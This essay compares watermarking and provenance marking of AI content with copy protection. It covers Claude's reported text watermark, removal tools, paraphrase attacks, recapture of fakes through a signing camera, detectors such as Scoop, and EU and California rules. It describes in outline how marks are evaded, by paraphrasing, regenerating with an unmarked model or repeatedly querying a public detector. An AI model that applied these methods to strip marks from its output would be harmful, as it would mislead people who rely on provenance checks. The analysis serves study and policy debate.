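The quality estimates are also rough, because they come from ten volunteers who reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination. The second assumption of Harel-Canada and colleagues' critique, that machines judge writing poorly, is probably the most outdated, since they tested judge models from 2025 or earlier and expected better ones to make the attack more viable. Zhang and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that progress would favour the attacker. They imagined asking a model for a good answer that also meets an arbitrary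 mathematical condition, so narrow that only one good answer would qualify. A model able to comply would have no choice of words left in which to put a watermark.

An attacker may not need any of this. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that someone with an unmarked model of similar quality can ignore the marked text and ask that model for a fresh answer.

### Claude's watermark and the tools to remove it

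In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark the text its Claude models generate worldwide, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words, rather than adding a bonus to words on a green list. Neither word becomes more common overall, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it.

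The evidence still builds up word by word, so short passages, exact facts and most code carry little of it. None of the three sets of experiments above included SynthID-Text. The most similar scheme they tested was EXP, which also leaves the model's overall word frequencies alone. Zhang and colleagues' random walk reduced EXP's average z-score from 3.5 to 0.7.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely and that replacing every word will. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, adds that the mark may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, or when someone mixes the text into other writing. Neither page gives a figure for how much rewriting the mark can take. The help page also says that, for six older models, the mark may be unreliable even in unedited text if a developer changes the settings that control how the model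 samples its words.

Removal tools appeared within days. The best known was Watermarks Remover, by Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider, Meyer wrote the first version in about five hours, and by 19 August it had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub. The tool deletes hidden characters and metadata and then rewrites the text, but it is not guaranteed to remove the watermark.

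SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), a summary of a Bleeping Computer report, was more sceptical. It said such tools often only strip metadata or hidden characters, and that Meyer was among the developers who admitted that the rewriting did not work yet. Stripping hidden characters does not affect Claude's watermark, because Anthropic does not add any.

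The developers could not test their tools properly because Anthropic had not publicly released its detector. In early December it was still in private preview, open only to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other organisations. A developer could imitate the published method with a different key and test a tool on that, which would give useful but indirect evidence. CREATe, a university research centre, treats Meyer's tool as proof that people can hack the watermark. The evidence does not prove this, although any tool that rewrites thoroughly enough should succeed.

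Part of the demand came from people who weren't trying to pass off AI writing as their own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with marked documents. Meyer supports labelling AI content but objects that a watermark treats authorship as all or nothing. Anthropic replies that a light proofread leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but concedes that the watermark can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited.

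### A copy or a new text?

A camcorder recording is a worse copy of the same film, which is what the pirate wants, while a paraphrase is a different text. How much that matters depends on what the text is for. Someone who wants to repost an article word for word has to keep the mark along with the words. A student who needs an essay doesn't care about the exact wording. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack with such uses in mind, so its output can even differ in meaning from the original, as long as it would get the same grade.

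The effort also differs, because playing a film already produces the picture that a camera records, whereas nobody has to paraphrase a text to read it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues similarly argue in favour of watermarks that machine-written text used to be mostly undetectable by default, but with a watermark somebody has to make an effort to avoid detection.

Anthropic suggests that once a person has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if the person did the rewriting, but if another model did it, the text is as much AI-generated as before.

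Unlike a camcorder, that other model may add a mark of its own. A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark regardless of who wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. 凤凰网 also reports a comment to Business Insider that EU law may require the provider of a watermark removal tool that rewrites text with AI to mark the new text. But each company has its own key, and some may use other methods, so someone who checked the rewritten text only with Anthropic's detector would probably find no watermark.

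## Is marking AI content harder or easier than copy protection was?

Marking is harder than copy protection in at least one way, because recapture can add a misleading mark as well as remove a true one. A pirate who filmed a cinema screen got only an unprotected copy of the film. But some cameras attach a signed provenance record to each picture they take, so a photo of a fake taken with one has a genuine record showing that it came from a camera.

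### A signature on a picture of a screen

Gillmor and Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describe how a fake video could be laundered through the "analog hole". Someone generates the video, plays it on a high-resolution monitor, and films the monitor with a camera that signs its footage, so that the monitor fills the frame. The camera works correctly and its signature is valid, even though the scene existed only on the monitor.

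Gillmor and Stanley list other ways to obtain a false record, such as extracting the camera's secret key or feeding it a false GPS signal. If someone steals a key, the maintainers of the list of trusted signers can remove it once they learn of the theft. After a recapture, there is no stolen key to remove. Young and colleagues point out that a valid manifest doesn't prove that content is true. They name the Google Pixel 10 and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among recent devices with the C2PA standard built in, so the equipment for a recapture is already on sale.

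A watermark could sometimes expose the trick. Some watermarks survive a photograph of a screen, so if the fake came from a generator that marks its pictures, a program might find an AI watermark in a photograph whose manifest lists a camera as the source. Nemecek and colleagues caught false manifests with this kind of comparison. This comparison wouldn't help if the forger had removed the watermark first or used a generator that doesn't add one.

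### Can anyone spot the recapture?

In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell recaptured photographs from originals. They showed 43 adults at their university 16 photographs, half of them originals and half recaptured from large, high-quality televisions. The participants knew that some were recaptures, whereas someone scrolling through the news would not be looking for them. They still judged only 50.15% of the photographs correctly, no better than guessing, and most said they had no confidence in their answers.

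Liu and colleagues' defence, Scoop, compares two estimates of depth. One comes from a sensor, found on some phones, that measures the distance to each part of the scene by emitting light and detecting its return. The other comes from an AI model that estimates depth from the picture alone, and a good recapture misleads it much as it misleads a person. If a picture of a room fills the frame, the sensor measures a flat surface where the model infers a room, and Scoop highlights the mismatch for the viewer. It can't just flag every flat surface, because most are things like walls and floors.

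Liu and colleagues tested this on 122 scenes, of which 78 were recaptures from televisions, a projector or cardboard cutouts of people. Scoop detected 94.81% of the recaptures with an iPhone 14 Pro and 74.03% with a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, whose depth sensor handles reflections and complicated scenes less well.

The Scoop paper gives the iPhone's false alarm rate, the share of harmless scenes wrongly flagged, as 0.02%. That can't be right, because a single false alarm among 44 harmless scenes would be 2.3%. The paper's other percentages fit 77 recaptures and 45 harmless scenes (the Samsung phone's false alarm rate of 17.78%, for example, is 8 out of 45). One out of 45 is 0.022, so the 0.02% is probably a fraction printed as a percentage, and the real rate was about 2%.

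This matters because most signed photographs will be genuine. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 are recaptures, and Scoop catches 95 of them. At a false alarm rate of 0.02%, it would also flag about 20 genuine photographs. At 2.2%, it would flag about 2,200, and only one warning in 24 would be correct.

Current hardware limits Scoop's range to about 8 metres on the phones Liu and colleagues tested, but better sensors alone won't fix Scoop's other limits. They designed it for flat displays and expect it to fail against a 3D-printed model with the right shape. It also can't distinguish a doctored contract shown on a screen from a real one, because both are flat. Scoop gives the same warning for a genuine photograph of a television showing a real event, so a person still has to decide what the warning means.

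Attackers have made progress as well. In *Chimera*, Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) produced fake photographs that carried genuine camera signatures and fooled both recapture detectors and AI-image detectors. Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) showed that an attacker can fool the kind of infrared depth sensor Scoop relies on, because the sensor and the camera use different wavelengths of light.

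Their own defence avoids this weakness by using the dual-pixel sensors already in modern smartphone cameras. These sensors record two slightly different views from the same light as the picture. A program estimates depth from the two views and checks it against the picture. In their tests, this caught every recapture and rejected no genuine photograph. But the defence still relies on a mismatch in depth, so the doctored contract would presumably pass.

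### Is one clean copy still enough?

Leaks are less of a problem for marking than for copy protection. Biddle and colleagues argued that one leaked copy defeats DRM, which is true of a film because the same copy serves everyone who wants it. People mostly want different things from AI, such as an essay on a set topic or a picture for a particular advertisement. A clean copy of one student's essay is no use to a student with a different assignment. Somebody has to remove the mark from each output separately, and many people won't bother because they're careless or have nothing to hide.

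Suppose people post 10,000 AI pictures and remove the marks from 500 of them. The marks still identify 95% of the pictures. If every picture is seen by the same number of people, the marks also cover 95% of the views. By contrast, if these were 10,000 copies of one film, a single unprotected copy could supply everyone.

Now suppose that one of the 500 is a fake news photograph that 5 million people see. The marks still identify 95% of the pictures, but only about 16% of the views. As with a pirated film, one person had to remove the mark only once for every later viewer to see an unmarked copy. So marks can be useful for filtering spam or estimating how much of a website is AI-generated, but nearly useless against a single fake that matters in an election.

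Once a fact-checker has identified a viral fake, a platform can store its fingerprint and label further copies. Young and colleagues note that companies already use this sort of matching to find known harmful images. The label would come too late for the first viewers, who may be most of the audience if the fake spreads quickly.

Removing the mark from each output separately may also take little effort. Once a programmer has written a removal tool, other people can use it on any number of pictures or essays, as they used DeCSS to decrypt DVDs. The argument that one unprotected copy is enough to defeat copy protection therefore applies to the tool, even when it doesn't apply to the content. A good tool could reduce the work to a few seconds, so marking is mostly useful for content from people who never look for one.

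Marking AI content also has an advantage over copy protection in who controls the detector. People who wanted to watch pirated films could avoid Cinavia by buying a player without a detector. But a teacher or newspaper checking for an AI mark wants to know the result, and the person who supplied the content can't turn off the check.

But someone whose generator never adds a mark faces none of these obstacles and doesn't need an analog hole. Only the studio could make the film a pirate wanted to copy, whereas a forger can often choose between several suitable generators. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no marks. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* makes a similar point about students, who could use a service outside the EU or run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computers.

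### Is it better to mark some content than none?

In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings Institution guide, Srinivasan (2024) argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion difficult enough that most AI content remains identifiable. Fooling a detector takes some technical skill, and marking the output of popular models would cover a lot of what people generate. Srinivasan concedes that marks will be "of limited use in high-stakes settings", and that even a 1% false positive rate is probably too high for many uses, including education.

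Since Srinivasan wrote this in January 2024, EU law has begun to require marks, which strengthens the case because it should increase coverage. But the tools for removing Claude's watermark weaken the case. Although unreliable so far, they suggest that users may soon need less skill to evade detection.

The main objection is that partial marking could make the remaining fakes more convincing. Ziv (2026) warns of "a false sense of confidence in content marked as genuine" in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion piece in Time. Such confidence would make a recaptured fake with a camera's signature more convincing. An unmarked fake could also become more convincing if people came to expect a label on anything made with AI. In the example above, the 500 laundered pictures would look more authentic because the other 9,500 had labels. The size of this effect would depend partly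 on what a checking tool displays when it finds no mark. Many people may read "No mark found" as "genuine", although it is a much weaker claim.

Conversely, viewers might distrust real content because it has no signature. Gillmor and Stanley worry that, if signed video became the norm, this could happen to footage from people in developing countries or low-income neighbourhoods who film abuses by the authorities but can't afford an approved device. It could also happen to videos edited with a small developer's program, because newsrooms would mostly trust signatures from companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. Young and colleagues similarly expect people to grow more sceptical of content without provenance data as provenance data becomes more common, and they say that footage of human rights abuses may need other evidence.

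Having a signature can also be risky. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules for AI. A documentary filmmaker who uses no AI installs editing software and enters her name during setup. By default, the software adds her account details to the Content Credentials of every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file still contains her name.

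In an earlier article, Techdirt argued that the EU's rules mostly burden people who use AI properly, because a label doesn't show whether someone used AI for help with English or to deceive. Copy protection was unfair in a similar way, because players restricted what paying customers could do with their copies, but pirated files carried no restrictions.

Gillmor and Stanley also doubt that the deception is as serious as people fear. Newspapers still print photographs decades after Photoshop arrived, because readers judge a picture by who published it and whether anyone disputes it. They expect people to adapt to deepfakes too. That's plausible for pictures from a known newspaper, but less so for a clip from a stranger, because the viewer may have little besides the clip itself to judge it by.

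These objections are strongest when an important decision depends on a single picture or essay, and Srinivasan expects marks to be of little use in those cases anyway. They are weaker when a platform uses marks to sort millions of items and nobody treats the result as proof.

### What the laws require

The 2005 bill would have required recording devices to comply with copy-protection signals, whereas today's laws mostly put duties on the companies that generate or distribute AI content. The California dates below come from Young and colleagues, who described the state's AI Transparency Act in January 2026, when lawmakers were still amending it.

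| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 bill | Makers, importers and sellers of devices that digitize analog video | Obey two copy-protection signals | Never passed |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | Mark output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| California | Providers of generative AI systems | Add a hidden mark, offer a visible one and provide a public detection tool | August 2026 |
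| California | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it to users | January 2027 |
| California | Sites that host AI models | Not knowingly offer generators that fail to add the required marks | January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users a hidden provenance mark | 1 January 2028 |

The EU's marking duty covers synthetic text, images, audio and video. The compliance date depends on whether a company put its system on the market before 2 August (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The grace period for older systems has expired (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

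According to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), the EU's marking duty exempts systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially alter the user's input, as well as systems authorised by law to detect or prevent crime. The EU is still writing common technical standards for the marks, so in some cases companies have to comply before they know exactly what will count.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the EU's current code as voluntary. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will still become an important reference point for showing compliance. The marking duty doesn't cover cameras or recorders, so the EU has not tried to close the analog hole at the device.

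California demands more of the mark itself, which must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues say that neither hidden watermarks nor visible labels can feasibly meet this standard, and that even novices can erase visible labels. The feasibility condition may spare companies an impossible duty, but it also leaves unclear how much the law requires.

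A public detection tool could make watermarks easier to remove. An attacker can alter a picture, submit it to the tool, and repeat until the tool no longer detects the watermark. SDMI's contestants could use an online checker this way. Young and colleagues recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

The duty on platforms is closer to the old idea of compulsory detectors, except that platforms only have to inform users, not block anything. Young and colleagues worry about which data will count. The law refers to widely adopted specifications, which could include the ordinary metadata that cameras have long written into files and that anyone can edit. A platform might then show users a forged date or place as provenance.

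The rule for hosting sites can make it harder to find generators that never mark their output, but it doesn't affect copies of those generators that people have already downloaded.

California's law does cover recording devices, but it will require new cameras, phones and voice recorders to let users certify what they record, whereas the 2005 bill would have required recorders to block copying of some content. Users will be able to turn certification off. According to Young and colleagues, the law does not require a device to check whether it is pointing at a screen. If manufacturers comply by building in C2PA, many more people will own a camera that can sign its recordings, including some who want to sign fakes.
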